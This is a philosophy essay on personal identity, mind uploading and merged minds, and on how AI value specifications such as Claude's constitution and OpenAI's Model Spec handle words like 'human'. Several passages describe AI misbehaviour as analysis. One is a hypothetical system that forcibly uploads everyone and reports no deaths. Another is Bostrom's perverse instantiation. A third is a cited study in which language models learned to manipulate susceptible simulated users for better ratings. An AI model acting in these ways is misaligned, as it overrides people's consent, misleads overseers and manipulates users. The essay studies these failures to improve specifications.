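The benefits of merging minds might be worth the loss of one's separate life. Sotala and Valpola imagine an economist who merges with a physicist and notices a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. Merging could also solve problems of trust, since people who fully share their goals have no reason to leave the work to each other. Sotala and Valpola describe degrees of merger, from an occasional exchange of information to complete integration. An "exocortex", an artificial extension of the brain that would take months or years to grow together with it, might allow several streams of conscious thought to draw on one set of memories.

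Danaher and Petersen defend the most extreme version, a hivemind in which people who might have been independent agents have dissolved into a collective and have no moral value of their own. They first ask for an open mind, because a white European man of the late 1700s would probably have endorsed slavery, and our attachment to individuals might be a mistake too. They then argue that a hivemind could offer closer intimacy, better problem-solving, freedom from selfishness, and a meaningful part in something larger and longer-lasting than oneself.

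The argument about solving problems is the most convincing, because it matters much more that somebody cures cancer than who does it. The argument about selfishness proves less than it seems to, because a merged mind that cares equally about all its parts is looking after itself and could still be ruthless to anyone outside. Danaher and Petersen say that the ideal of intimacy gives us no reason to stop before removing the last barrier between people, but people who long to be close to someone generally want that person to remain a separate person.

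They also suggest that joining a collective could be a practical way to live longer, since companies outlive their founders. Yet in discussing consent, they compare complete dissolution with voluntary euthanasia or suicide, though they note that parts of the person would live on in the hivemind, which recalls Parfit's partial survival. Whether Ana should see the offer as a longer life or a painless death depends on how much she values those parts.

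Danaher and Petersen insist on consent and recommend trying milder forms of merger first. But consent may not be very free, because Sotala and Valpola expect that uploads willing to merge could outcompete those that refuse, until much of humanity no longer cared about preserving personal identity. They ask whether the law should restrict merger to prevent such pressure, and whether forcing someone to merge would be murder. If the merged person is somebody new, forced merger would be very like murder. An animalist could say that the victim is still alive, but it would still be an extremely serious assault.

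### Eight billion people, one mind

Suppose that everyone joins the network. Eight billion healthy bodies still eat, sleep and have children, but one mind thinks with all their brains. Each child's brain joins soon after birth. Has humanity gone extinct, shrunk to one member or lost its autonomy?

Danaher and Petersen distinguish rational unity, which means sharing beliefs, desires and plans, from phenomenological unity, which means sharing experiences. If people share only beliefs, desires and plans, eight billion of them still have separate experiences but no longer decide anything for themselves, even though humanity as a whole might control its future better than ever. If their experiences have merged too, there may be only one subject left. On Lewis's view there are still eight billion people, who now share all their stages, so whether humanity has shrunk to one depends on how we count.

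| Definition | Verdict on the merger |
|---|---|
| Greaves, 1.1 | No catastrophe: the species is alive and having children |
| Greaves, 1.2 | No catastrophe: intelligent, sentient life from Earth continues |
| Torres, terminal and final extinction | No extinction |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | No extinction; existential only if civilization has collapsed, or if the merged mind's influence isn't human influence |
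| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | Survival if we count bodies; a drastic fall in population if we count minds |
| Finneron-Burns | Bodies and reason remain; unclear whether one mind can have a culture |
| Bostrom and Ord | No extinction; whether potential was lost is left to a theory of value |
| Greaves, 3.1 and expected value | Left to a theory of value |

Species definitions count a world of happy uploads as a catastrophe, but they do not count the merger as one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's autonomy condition might not cover the merger either, because the condition concerns domination by AI systems, and this mind consists of human brains. The condition would apply more clearly if an AI at the centre of the network made most of the decisions.

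Under value definitions, we can count the loss only once we have decided how much a merged life is worth. Suppose a year of one separate life is worth 1, so eight billion people produce 8 billion a year, and extinction is worth 0. With Greaves's lower threshold of 50 per cent, a permanent merger is an existential catastrophe if a year of the merged mind's life is worth less than 4 billion. Someone who counts happiness by the number of subjects who feel it will probably think it is worth far less than that, while someone who cares most about knowledge or achievement may think that humanity has gained. Sebo suggests in *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds* that connected minds could upset our individualistic ideas about what we owe each other, and they would do so in this calculation.

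Someone who thinks of humanity as Parfit thought of nations does not have to decide whether humanity survives the merger or goes extinct. Bodies, memories and knowledge continue, but people are no longer separate. On Schechtman's person-life view, losing that separateness could be worse than it first seems, because the merged mind has nobody else to share a life with.

A single mind would also make mistakes harder to correct, whoever it was. Sotala and Valpola think that cutting the connections might produce separate minds again, but ask whether there is a stage after which splitting would cause serious damage. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that groups of emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group could make it more likely that human values are overridden, but could also help solve global coordination problems.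 A merged humanity would have no wars, but there would be nobody outside it to notice if it started to go wrong. People who shared a link but kept their own minds would coordinate less perfectly, but some of them could still object.

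## Checking an AI value specification for assumptions about identity

Engineers may one day put an AI system in charge of Ana's scanner, her implants or the network that joins her to her neighbours. What it does with them will depend on its value specification, the statements, rules or learned objectives that set out what the system should protect or promote. The people who write these specifications have today's humans in mind, whose bodies, memories and life stories have always gone together, so they see little need to explain a word like "human". In a world of uploads the system would still have to apply that word, and it could go badly wrong while following its instructions.

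A reader can check such a text in five steps:

1. List the words for those the system protects, such as "human", "humanity", "people" and "us", and separately the words for those it obeys, such as "user". Add any verb that presupposes an answer about survival, such as "kill".
2. For each word, ask whether it refers to individuals or to a group, and whether it could refer to bodies, minds or both.
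3. Apply the text to mass uploading, gradual enhancement and merger. Vary the details, because a harmless scan or a second copy can change the result.
4. Under each account of identity, record whether the text permits the change, forbids it or leaves it open.
5. Where the results differ, find the word responsible and ask the people who wrote it what they want it to cover.

The two lists in step 1 can differ. For example, a system might protect uploads without taking orders from them, as a hospital does with babies. In step 4, "leaves it open" is a valid result. An animalist, a follower of Parfit or someone who has never thought about personal identity could write a rule that protects "people", and a reader couldn't tell from the wording which of them wrote it.

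### A toy rule

Testing the rule "never kill a human and never let humanity die out" requires assumptions about what "humanity" means, because an account of identity doesn't settle that. This test assumes that a psychological reader counts as human anyone who is psychologically continuous, by any reliable cause, with a person born human. A biological reader counts only living human organisms, and a narrative reader counts anyone living out a human life story. For each reader, humanity lasts as long as there are humans in that sense. The test cases are a scan that destroys the brain and starts one upload, enhancement that continues until no living tissue is left, and a merger that joins everyone's brains into one mind while their bodies stay healthy.

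| Change | Psychological reading | Biological reading | Narrative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass uploading | Permits it: nobody dies | Forbids it: everybody dies, and so does the species | Leaves it open: the upload's story is true only if the upload is the same person |
| Gradual enhancement | Permits it, however much people change | Permits the early steps and forbids the last ones, perhaps with no exact line between them | Permits changes that people can explain as their own; leaves the rest open |
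| Merger | Forbids it: one human mind remains, but the original people are gone | Permits it: every organism is alive | Forbids it: nobody's separate life continues |

No account in the table is the most cautious in every case, so an engineer can't choose one on that basis. The biological account is stricter than the psychological one about uploading but laxer about merger. Consent makes no difference to any of the nine results, because the rule doesn't mention it.

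Suppose the system uses the psychological reading and has orders never to let humanity die out. Asteroids and pandemics threaten bodies, whereas engineers can store backups of uploads in many places. If the chance of extinction per century is 1 in 1,000 for people with bodies and 1 in 1,000,000 for uploads, the chance over a hundred centuries is about 9.5 per cent for people with bodies and 0.01 per cent for uploads. The system therefore has a strong reason to upload everybody, including people who try to escape. Under the psychological reading, uploading kills no one, so nothing in the rule forbids it and the system reports no deaths afterwards.

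Supervisors who look only at the death toll would see no deaths. They would learn more from figures that don't depend on a theory of identity: how many living brains the system destroyed, how many minds it started, and how many people had agreed beforehand. In this case the first two figures would each be eight billion, and the third might be a few thousand.

A system that uses the biological reading makes the opposite mistake. Suppose Ana is eighty and a disease is destroying her neurons. She wants doctors to replace them with circuits over several years, and later to replace the rest of her failing organs. She has read the arguments about identity and is willing to take the risk. The system classes the last stages as killing and blocks the treatment. It might also shut down clinics elsewhere, because if enough people made Ana's choice, humanity as it defines the term would die out. If the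 psychological account is right, Ana could have survived through the treatment, and the system has left her to die of the disease. If animalism is right, the treatment would have ended her life, but so will the disease, and patients are already allowed to choose operations that could kill them.

The obvious fix is to forbid the system from transforming anyone without their consent. That rules out forced uploading under every account of identity, along with the forced merger that the biological reading would have allowed. The requirement helps Ana only if her consent also excuses what the rule would otherwise count as killing. The specification also needs a rule for identifying whose consent it is, including after the change.

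### Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

Two AI companies have published long texts about how they want their systems to behave. Anthropic calls its text for the Claude models a constitution. During training, the model uses the constitution's principles to criticize and revise its own answers (Fortune, 2026), so it has to interpret any word the text leaves undefined. The constitution also contains hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), it requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity.

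"Disempower" makes this phrase stronger than the toy rule. Someone who drags people into a scanner has taken away their power over their own lives, whether or not the scan kills them. The word also gives a reason to object to a forced merger that leaves every body healthy. But the phrase doesn't imply any theory of identity, so it leaves open what counts as "humanity." If everybody uploads willingly and the uploads run the world, a reader with a biological view of identity could say that humanity has lost all its power, and one with a psychological view could say that it has never had more. Gradual enhancement is harder still, since no single step would kill or disempower humanity. A full check would need the whole sentence around the phrase, because "most people alive" and "the human species" would give different results.

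OpenAI's value specification is called the Model Spec. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, has five underlying values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous version and found the two "philosophically and practically similar". An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is no longer in force, but its wording shows how the check works on a real text.

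One of the specification's high-level principles is that "Humanity should be in control of how AI is used". Its definitions section covers seven terms, including "user" and "token", but not "human" or "humanity". So the principle leaves open whether humanity would be in control of an AI that took its orders from uploads, or from one mind that used eight billion brains. Another rule forbids the assistant to "encourage or enable self-harm". If Ana asks the assistant to book her a destructive scan, the rule's wording alone doesn't settle whether it would be helping her to die, as one account of identity implies, or to have an unusual operation, as another does.

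OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models are supposed to follow instructions, within limits. The 2025 version of the Spec describes its fixed rules as mostly prohibitions, and if two of them conflict, the model should do nothing. Unlike a system following the toy rule, a system that followed the Spec would have no mission to save the species, and so no reason of its own to upload anybody, whatever it took uploads to be. This protects against forced uploading better than a definition of "human" would, but a system could still make the opposite error by interpreting a prohibition too strictly and refusing to help Ana.

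OpenAI has an ordinary reason not to write about uploading. It usually aims to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, and nobody can upload a human being yet. It also compares the Spec to a written constitution, which can't foresee every case and needs later rulings to fill the gaps. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and the October revision makes five, so any check of the text has to be repeated. Under the 2025 version, however, a model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore later ones. If engineers clarified "humanity" in a new version, a model still running on the old one would not be bound by the change.

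A worked example might help more than a definition. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A request to replace a dying brain would be a difficult case, and the company would have to decide what it thinks, or at least how a model should behave while people disagree, to write the example answer.

### What people would want if they knew more

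OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Researchers have long considered going further and basing an AI's whole objective on what people want. Nobody would then have to define "human survival". The system would protect people's bodies if they wanted to survive in them, or build the scanners needed for uploading if they preferred that.

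The best-known version is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. The system would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agree. In one of his examples, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew that, he would clearly still be the same person, but he would ask for B, so B is what he really wants.

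To work out what Ana would ultimately think about uploading, the system might have to predict her views after decades of study, with much faster thought and a better character. It would then be predicting the result of another gradual enhancement. Ana at a hundred had kept about 5 per cent of her earlier psychological connections, and the extrapolated Ana might keep fewer. Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem and distinguished wishes close to a person, which she would accept after a short explanation, from distant ones, which she would endorse only after a long education. A system could give the distant wishes less weight, but someone would still have to decide how much less.

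Philosophers had already argued about whether an idealized self has any authority over the real one. On full-information accounts, what is good for someone is what she would want if she knew everything relevant about the lives open to her. In 1995 Connie Rosati objected that nobody can fully know what a life is like without taking up the point of view of the person living it. No one could take up all these points of view at once, since some lives need religious faith and others need its absence, and anyone who had been through all of the lives would have been changed by the experience. Rosati doubted that this changed person would still be the one whose good was in question, or that the original person would have any reason to care what the changed one preferred.

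The objection is especially serious for uploading. To know what life as an upload is like, the idealized Ana would have to live as one, at least in the system's prediction. If uploads aren't the people they remember being, then the adviser who recommends the scan is somebody else, who is glad to exist. The system can treat that advice as Ana's own considered view only by assuming that she would survive the scan, but whether she would survive is the question people hoped the method would settle.

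A defender could reply that the informed self is an adviser, and an adviser doesn't have to be you. Peter Railton's version of the theory asks what the informed self would want the ordinary self to want, and people often follow advice from doctors. But a patient can ignore her doctor, whereas this system would act on the advice without asking the ordinary self. David Sobel also worried that an idealized self might look at the real one as we would look at ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that the real one would be better off dead. An extrapolated Ana who thinks a million times faster than the real Ana might see little point in keeping the real one alive.

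### Making "us" happy

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where an AI achieves its programmers' stated goal in a way they never intended. An AI told to make us happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom adds that it could do even better by its own standard if it uploaded our minds, gave them the digital equivalent of a drug, recorded one minute of bliss and played it over and over on fast computers. He notes that this works as long as the digital minds count as "us".

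A strict definition of "us" would therefore block the loop, but the system would go back to the electrodes. Changing the account of identity only changes which disaster happens, because the main fault is in the word "happy".

The loop is also a strange case for the psychological account, because each minute continues Ana's psychology from the same recorded state, but nobody in the second minute remembers the first. A million repetitions would give her a million one-minute continuations, none of which leads to the next. On the narrative account, this would hardly be a life at all. Bostrom expects that a superintelligent system would understand that we hadn't meant this but would do it anyway, because its goal was to make us happy rather than to do what we meant.

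### Preferences that the system can change

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and learn about them mainly from human behaviour. A machine that isn't sure whether Ana wants to be scanned therefore has a reason to ask her, and to let her switch it off.

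Her behaviour is less useful because, as Olson points out, biological and psychological survival have always gone together. When Ana looks both ways before crossing the road, a machine can't tell whether she is trying to keep her body or her memories. It would have to use what people say about imaginary cases, where their answers are least reliable.

Preferences also change, and a machine can change them. Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues studied this in 2024 in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual mathematical model, a person's preferences stay fixed while the AI acts. In theirs, the preferences belong to the situation that the AI's actions can alter. If θ₀ stands for Ana's preferences today and θₜ for those she has in year *t*, the system could add up the value of each year in at least two ways:

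- by her present preferences: Σ R(year *t*; θ₀)
- by the preferences she has at the time: Σ R(year *t*; θₜ)

Suppose that Ana rates an ordinary year at 10 and an enhanced year at 2, but would rate an enhanced year at 12 once she was enhanced. By her present preferences, ten ordinary years score 100 and ten enhanced years score 20. By the preferences she would have at the time, they score 100 and 120, so a system that uses those preferences would enhance her today, against her wishes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows influence that people wouldn't want or makes the system too cautious. For example, if every earlier and later self has to approve of a change, the system can't help a teenager acquire a taste that the teenager now finds embarrassing.

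Both sums assume that θ₀ and θₜ belong to one person. That assumption is safe for a change of taste. But if the change is a destructive scan, the later satisfaction might belong to someone else, in which case it doesn't compensate Ana. The formula can't show this because it represents preferences but not the people who hold them.

AI systems learn to exploit preferences they can influence. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognize and target them while behaving well towards the others. Uploads would be much easier to manipulate, since whoever controls the computer could edit the file until the upload approved of everything. Customer satisfaction after scanning would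 therefore be a very bad measure of a company's scanning service.

One response is to limit the influence directly. According to OpenAI's release notes, the October 2025 changes to the Model Spec discourage language that could make people emotionally reliant on the assistant. In the current version, supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Both ideas can be useful without an account of identity. Another response is to stop treating preferences as the target. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that a system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A scanning clinic's AI would then have duties like a surgeon's, but someone would still have to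 specify whether the patient's death counts as a complication.

### Who inherits the right to give instructions?

Suppose that after Ana is scanned, a mind wakes in the data centre, remembers her password and tells her AI assistant to sell her flat. Should the assistant sell it?

Under the 2025 version of the Model Spec, an instruction's authority depends on the role attached to the message, such as developer or user. OpenAI defines a user as a user of one of its products or of an application built on them, so an upload who logs in is a user whether or not she is Ana. But one rule does depend on identity. The assistant must keep to the limits agreed for a task unless "the original user or developer" approves a change. If Ana agreed to the limits before the scan, the wording doesn't settle whether the upload can extend them.

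If the scan leaves the woman unharmed, she and her upload may give different orders, which makes the problem practical. The 2025 version lets a later instruction override an earlier one with the same authority. That rule works when one person changes her mind, but if two people use the same account, it would give control of the flat to whoever gave the latest instruction.

In many of these cases, we can tell whose consent is needed without deciding who survived. A surgeon who wants to operate on the woman at home should ask her, and an engineer who wants to delete the upload should ask the upload. Each has authority over what happens to her from now on because it will happen to her, whoever she is. Identity matters for authority that comes from the past, such as ownership, promises and standing instructions. Even there, a society can transfer some powers without deciding who survived. Heirs,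 for example, receive property without being the person who died, but a power of attorney normally ends when the person who granted it dies.

Advance consent is more dangerous. Suppose the clinic offers Ana a free scan if she agrees that the upload will work for it without pay for ten years. If the upload is Ana, she made a bad bargain. If not, the clinic has created a new person and put her to work under a contract somebody else signed. There is a similar dispute in medicine. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a woman who signs a document refusing treatment if she develops dementia, and he thought doctors should honour it even if she later has dementia and seems happy. Rebecca Dresser answered that doctors should consider the interests of the patient in front of them, and some critics add that the patient may not be the person who signed. It seems safer to let uploads cancel any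 such agreement about their own treatment, because that protects them whichever theory of identity is right.

Copying would also give a person more power over collective decisions. If each upload inherits a full vote, Ana can win the local election by making ten thousand copies of herself, and she would gain the same advantage in any system that added up everyone's extrapolated wishes. The branching view, on which every copy is Ana, doesn't imply that she should have more votes than her neighbours. The copies could share one vote, at least until they had lived apart long enough to have interests of their own, but this rule would also encourage some people to count copies as one person when they clearly weren't.

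Merger has the opposite effect. A thousand people's passwords, votes and signatures end up with one mind. Banks and missile bases require two people to approve some actions because one of them may notice that the other has gone mad or been bribed. If the two have merged, the merged mind can still turn both keys and give both signatures, which are in a sense genuine, but no second person checks its decision. So an AI that needs independent approval should count a merged mind as one approver, even if that mind inherits everything from each of its members. This holds whether or not Ana survived the merger.

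### Leaving it to people's own considered choices

An alternative to defining identity is to let people decide for themselves. The AI would upload, enhance or connect only those who asked for it after careful thought. This would avoid both of the toy rule's errors, since the AI would not force anyone to be uploaded to save the species or keep Ana from a treatment she had good reason to want. Programmers would also not have to settle what personal identity is, which philosophers have debated since Locke without reaching agreement.

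A specification that lets each person decide whether to undergo a destructive scan still assumes that the decision affects only that person. If animalism is right, somebody who chooses the scan chooses to die and to bring a new person into existence, with her memories and possibly her debts. She may have the right to end her own life, but creating the new person affects someone who couldn't be asked. Parents make decisions of that kind all the time, and the law limits those decisions in ways it doesn't limit decisions about one's own life.

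The wording of the consent form can also assume an answer. "You will wake up in the data centre" assumes a psychological account, and "the procedure is fatal" assumes a biological one. The AI could instead explain that the machine will destroy her brain, that a mind with her memories will start up afterwards, and that informed people disagree about whether it will be her. Newsroom America reports that, under the current Model Spec, models should be truthful about what they are uncertain about, which would apply here. Customer reviews could not replace this explanation, because the uploads would recommend the scan whether or not the original customers had survived. The explanation would probably reduce sales, so a regulator may need to require it.

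The word "considered" raises a smaller version of Rosati's problem. Most people would want to reflect before making a choice like this, but longer and more intensive reflection changes a person more, and an AI that chose the reading list could cause much of that change. A waiting period, with advisers who have no stake in the choice, seems reasonable. But enhancing people's intelligence so that they could understand the question would not be a neutral way to prepare them to answer it.

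Individual choices also cannot settle what should happen to the group. Suppose that 95 per cent of people upload over fifty years, each after careful thought, and the rest are too scattered to keep hospitals open or find partners. Nobody forced those who remain to upload, but they can no longer live the life they chose. The result could be an existential catastrophe under a definition that requires the human species to survive, even though no one chose that outcome. An AI that respected every individual choice would have helped to bring it about, unless its instructions also required it to keep an ordinary human life available to people who wanted one.

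## Deciding while the right account of identity is unknown

Anyone deciding about the scan will have to do so before philosophers agree on what it does to people. Ana has to decide whether to have it, and her government has to decide whether to license the clinic. Either could make a fatal mistake by saying yes or, if Ana is dying, by saying no.

### What the surveys found

In autumn 2020 PhilPapers, a database of philosophical research, invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 of them (23 per cent) completed it. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show how many accepted or leaned towards each answer:

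| Question | Main answers | Philosophers who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Personal identity | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15% | 1,615 |
| Teletransporter that uses new matter | Survival 35%, death 40% | 1,575 |
| Brain replaced by a digital emulation | Survival 27%, death 54% | 1,016 |

The psychological view is by far the most popular, yet twice as many philosophers think a person who is uploaded dies as think they survive. Some supporters of the psychological view presumably require continuity to have its normal cause. Others may doubt that a computer could have a mind. In the same survey, 39 per cent thought some future AI systems would be conscious and 27 per cent thought none would. The uploading question also leaves open whether the replacement takes a second or ten years, which on Weber's view could decide whether anybody survives.

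PhilPapers asked a random sixth of respondents that question and let the others choose whether to answer it. People with a special interest in uploading could have skewed the result by choosing to answer, but the random sixth gave similar answers.

People who work on preserving the dead are more hopeful. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who research, fund or carry out the long-term preservation of human bodies and brains in the hope of reviving them. They invited 46 people and 22 replied. Asked whether an ideal emulation would be genuine revival, 16 (73 per cent) at least leaned towards yes, five (23 per cent) at least leaned towards no, and one was unsure. The group is tiny and has an obvious interest in the answer. Several of the paper's authors also run or work for preservation organizations and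 recruited respondents through their own networks.

Evidence about the general public is weaker still. In *Our Futures in Mind Uploading*, Thornton, Lang and colleagues (2024) showed 128 people a website with clips from a television comedy and a video game about uploaded characters. Afterwards, 38 per cent said they would upload if their body was dying, and 28 per cent would accept surviving as a copy. Only a minority saw life as an upload as directly continuing their previous self. The study had no control group, and the clips may have influenced the answers.

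A larger line of research measures whether people find mind uploading morally acceptable, not whether they think the person survives it. In the story used for *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, tiny robots replace a researcher's neurons one by one and copy his brain's functions to a computer. His body collapses and "he" wakes up inside the machine. Participants judged whether this was morally acceptable after reading that he had survived.

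*On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* did ask about survival, though its cases involve moving or wiping a brain rather than uploading one. It concludes that people seem to need very little to count someone as having survived. In an earlier experiment it describes, people rated survival on a scale from 0 to 9, and the average was 5.95 when the patient's psychology was preserved and 4.09 when it was lost, a surprisingly small difference. If people readily assume that the person who wakes up is the one who went to sleep, Ana's family would probably accept her upload as Ana, but their acceptance would be poor evidence that she was alive.

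About a third of the philosophers who chose either survival or death for the upload chose survival, so 30 per cent is a reasonable credence to use in an example. But that share doesn't measure the probability that a person survives uploading, because philosophers read the same books and share the same thought experiments. Their disagreement mainly shows that no argument so far has convinced most of them.

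### Why trials can't settle it

Regulators usually approve a risky operation after trials in which they can count the deaths. Suppose a clinic uploads 1,000 volunteers, and all 1,000 uploads report that they woke up feeling fine. If uploading preserves people, that is what the volunteers would say. If it kills them, that is what 1,000 new people with the volunteers' memories would say. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, makes the problem exact:

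odds of survival after the trial = odds before × (chance of these reports if they survived ÷ chance of these reports if they died)

For a faithful upload, the two chances are equal, so the fraction is 1. Someone who starts with a credence of 30 per cent should still have that credence after any number of happy uploads.

A respondent to McKenzie and colleagues made the same point about enthusiasm. A faithful emulation of someone who believed in uploading would still believe in it, while an emulation of a doubter might be distressed to learn that it had been uploaded. If the first customers were as optimistic as the practitioners, about three-quarters of the uploads would start out convinced that they had survived, but their conviction would only reflect what the people who signed up already believed.

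Leaving the brain intact doesn't help. Carboncopies, a foundation concerned with brain emulation, says the upload would probably be convinced that the procedure worked, while the person in the original body would be equally convinced that it failed. Every account of identity predicts both reactions. Ana couldn't find out by trying the procedure either. If she survived, she would remember lying down in the scanner. If she died, the upload would be a new person who seemed to remember the same thing, and Ana wouldn't be there to notice.

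Trials could still show that uploading fails. If the uploads had lost their childhood memories or their sense of humour, even the psychological account might imply that the customers had died. The 30 per cent credence applies only to faithful uploads, so a real clinic's customers should use a lower figure until trials show that its copies are faithful.

Tests for consciousness are difficult for a similar reason. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, imagines that surgeons replace the parts of your brain that do arithmetic and then ask you whether multiplying 5 by 5 feels any different. It might not, even if the implant isn't conscious, because the implant could send its results to the part of you that still is. He compares gradual replacement to Alzheimer's disease in a patient whose electronic assistant supplies the names she has forgotten. Unlike that patient, who probably knows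 that the assistant is helping her, someone with implants might never notice that their mind was shrinking.

### One risk shared by eight billion people

Suppose a government has a 30 per cent credence that destructive uploading preserves people and a 70 per cent credence that it kills them. If everyone uploads, the expected number of deaths is

0.7 × 8 billion = 5.6 billion.

This would be a good forecast if uploading were like an operation that kills 70 per cent of patients at random. The death toll would then almost certainly be within 150,000 of 5.6 billion, and about 2.4 billion people would live. But if a single account of identity is true, it is true of everybody, so the same procedure kills either all eight billion or none of them. The figure of 5.6 billion is an average of two outcomes and isn't close to either. (Max More's view is an exception, since it could imply that people who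 value transforming themselves survive and the rest don't.)

The table compares some policies. The comparison for harmless scanning is based on assigning 10 of the government's 30 percentage points to the version of the psychological account with a no-branching clause. On that version, a harmless scan ends the life of the person scanned.

| Policy | Expected deaths from scanning | Chance that nobody now alive survives |
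|---|---|---|
| Everyone uploads destructively | 5.6 billion | 70% |
| 99 per cent upload destructively | 5.54 billion | 0 |
| Half upload destructively | 2.8 billion | 0 |
| Everyone has a harmless scan | 0.8 billion | 10% |
| Everyone waits | 0 | 0 |

Each person who uploads destructively has a 70 per cent chance of dying under any of the first three policies. Uploading is no safer for one person because another decides against it, just as a flight is no safer for one parent because the other takes the train. But the children of those parents are much less likely to lose both. If 99 per cent of people upload, expected deaths are only slightly lower than if everyone does, but 80 million human beings remain whichever account of identity is true. That is enough to continue the species if they live close enough together to run hospitals and schools.

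The people who remain keep *Homo sapiens* going, which matters under the species definitions. They are also insurance for anyone who would accept uploads as successors, because if the uploads turn out to feel nothing, the remaining humans are the only ones left who can enjoy the future.

Harmless scanning looks much safer than destructive scanning, but it may not let people outlive their bodies. On the closest continuer theory, for example, only the destructive scan would move Ana into the computer. After a harmless scan, she stays with her body and still dies at ninety. Someone who shares Parfit's view of what matters will worry less about both this and the 0.8 billion deaths.

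Delaying uploading until philosophers agree on personal identity could also lose lives. About 60 million people die each year. If all of them could upload on their deathbeds, and the chance that this would save them is 30 per cent, a year's delay would lose 18 million lives in expectation. Agreement could take a very long time. Among philosophers who answered both the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys, most shifts in opinion were under 2 per cent.

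### Agar's wager

Agar argues that uploading would be irrational even if you were fairly confident that it would work. He names the argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, and models it on Pascal's wager about God. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), he first developed it in his book *Humanity's End*. He contrasts the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to become vastly more intelligent by turning into machines, with Searle, who thinks computers manipulate symbols without understanding anything.

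Searle imagines himself in a locked room with a rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside think that the room understands Chinese, although he doesn't understand a word. If computers are like the room, an upload is a machine with nobody inside. The wager has four outcomes:

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
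| You don't upload | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| You upload and the brain is destroyed | You live, with enormous enhancements | You are dead |

Agar says that a 20 per cent credence in Searle's conclusion, or even a lower one, is enough to make uploading irrational. To see what this requires, let *S* be the value of the life you would have if you stayed as you are, *U* the value of a successful upload, and *p* the probability of success. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet only when

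*p* × *U* > *S*, or *U* > *S* ÷ *p*.

With an 80 per cent chance of success, a successful upload has to be worth 1.25 times as much as staying. With the 30 per cent used above, it has to be worth 3.3 times as much. If value is measured in good years, the thresholds are:

| Good years left without uploading | Years an upload must be worth at 80 per cent | Years an upload must be worth at 30 per cent |
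|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,250 | 3,333 |
| 40 | 50 | 133 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 3.3 |

For someone with forty years left, a promise of ten thousand digital years would easily justify the risk of uploading. Agar therefore needs to show that staying biological is worth a lot and that uploading adds comparatively little. He expects medicine to end ageing before anyone can upload, so people who uploaded would be risking lives of perhaps a thousand years. He also thinks the extra benefits of uploading would matter less to us than their size suggests. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, though the average winnings are the same, because the first million buys most of what they want. Extreme enhancement might even make things worse by our present standards. For example, parents would be as horrified to learn that they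 would stop caring about their children as to learn that they could no longer protect them.

Both claims are open to doubt. The first is a forecast about which of two technologies will arrive sooner, and neither is available yet. The second may be true of extra intelligence, but it is less obviously true of extra centuries with one's family.

Levy, in *Searle's wager*, objects that a rule against doing anything that might kill you can't guide action, because it rules out far too much, including crossing the road. He also thinks uploading is less likely to be fatal than Agar supposes. According to a discussion published by IEET, Levy takes Agar to be saying that any chance of uploading being fatal is enough to rule it out, which might work for Pascal's infinite rewards but not when gains and losses are finite. Some of Agar's wording invites this reading, but his 2011 paper also accepts that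 a tiny probability wouldn't be enough. The objection also has little force against a risk of 20 per cent, since few healthy people would accept an operation that killed one patient in five.

Agar expected a poll of philosophers of mind to show some hostility to Searle's Chinese room argument. In the PhilPapers survey, 67 per cent of those who answered said that the room doesn't understand Chinese, and only 18 per cent said that it does. The respondents were philosophers of every kind, not just philosophers of mind, and someone can agree with Searle about the room but think that a faithful copy of a brain would be different. Still, a careful person considering such a copy could hardly ignore Searle's conclusion.

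The wager is about whether uploads are conscious, and doubts about identity make it stronger. If Ana is 80 per cent confident that uploads are conscious, and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a conscious upload would be her, she should put her chance of surviving at 40 per cent. A follower of Parfit, who thinks identity isn't what matters in survival, could ignore the doubt about identity but would still have to consider whether the upload is conscious.

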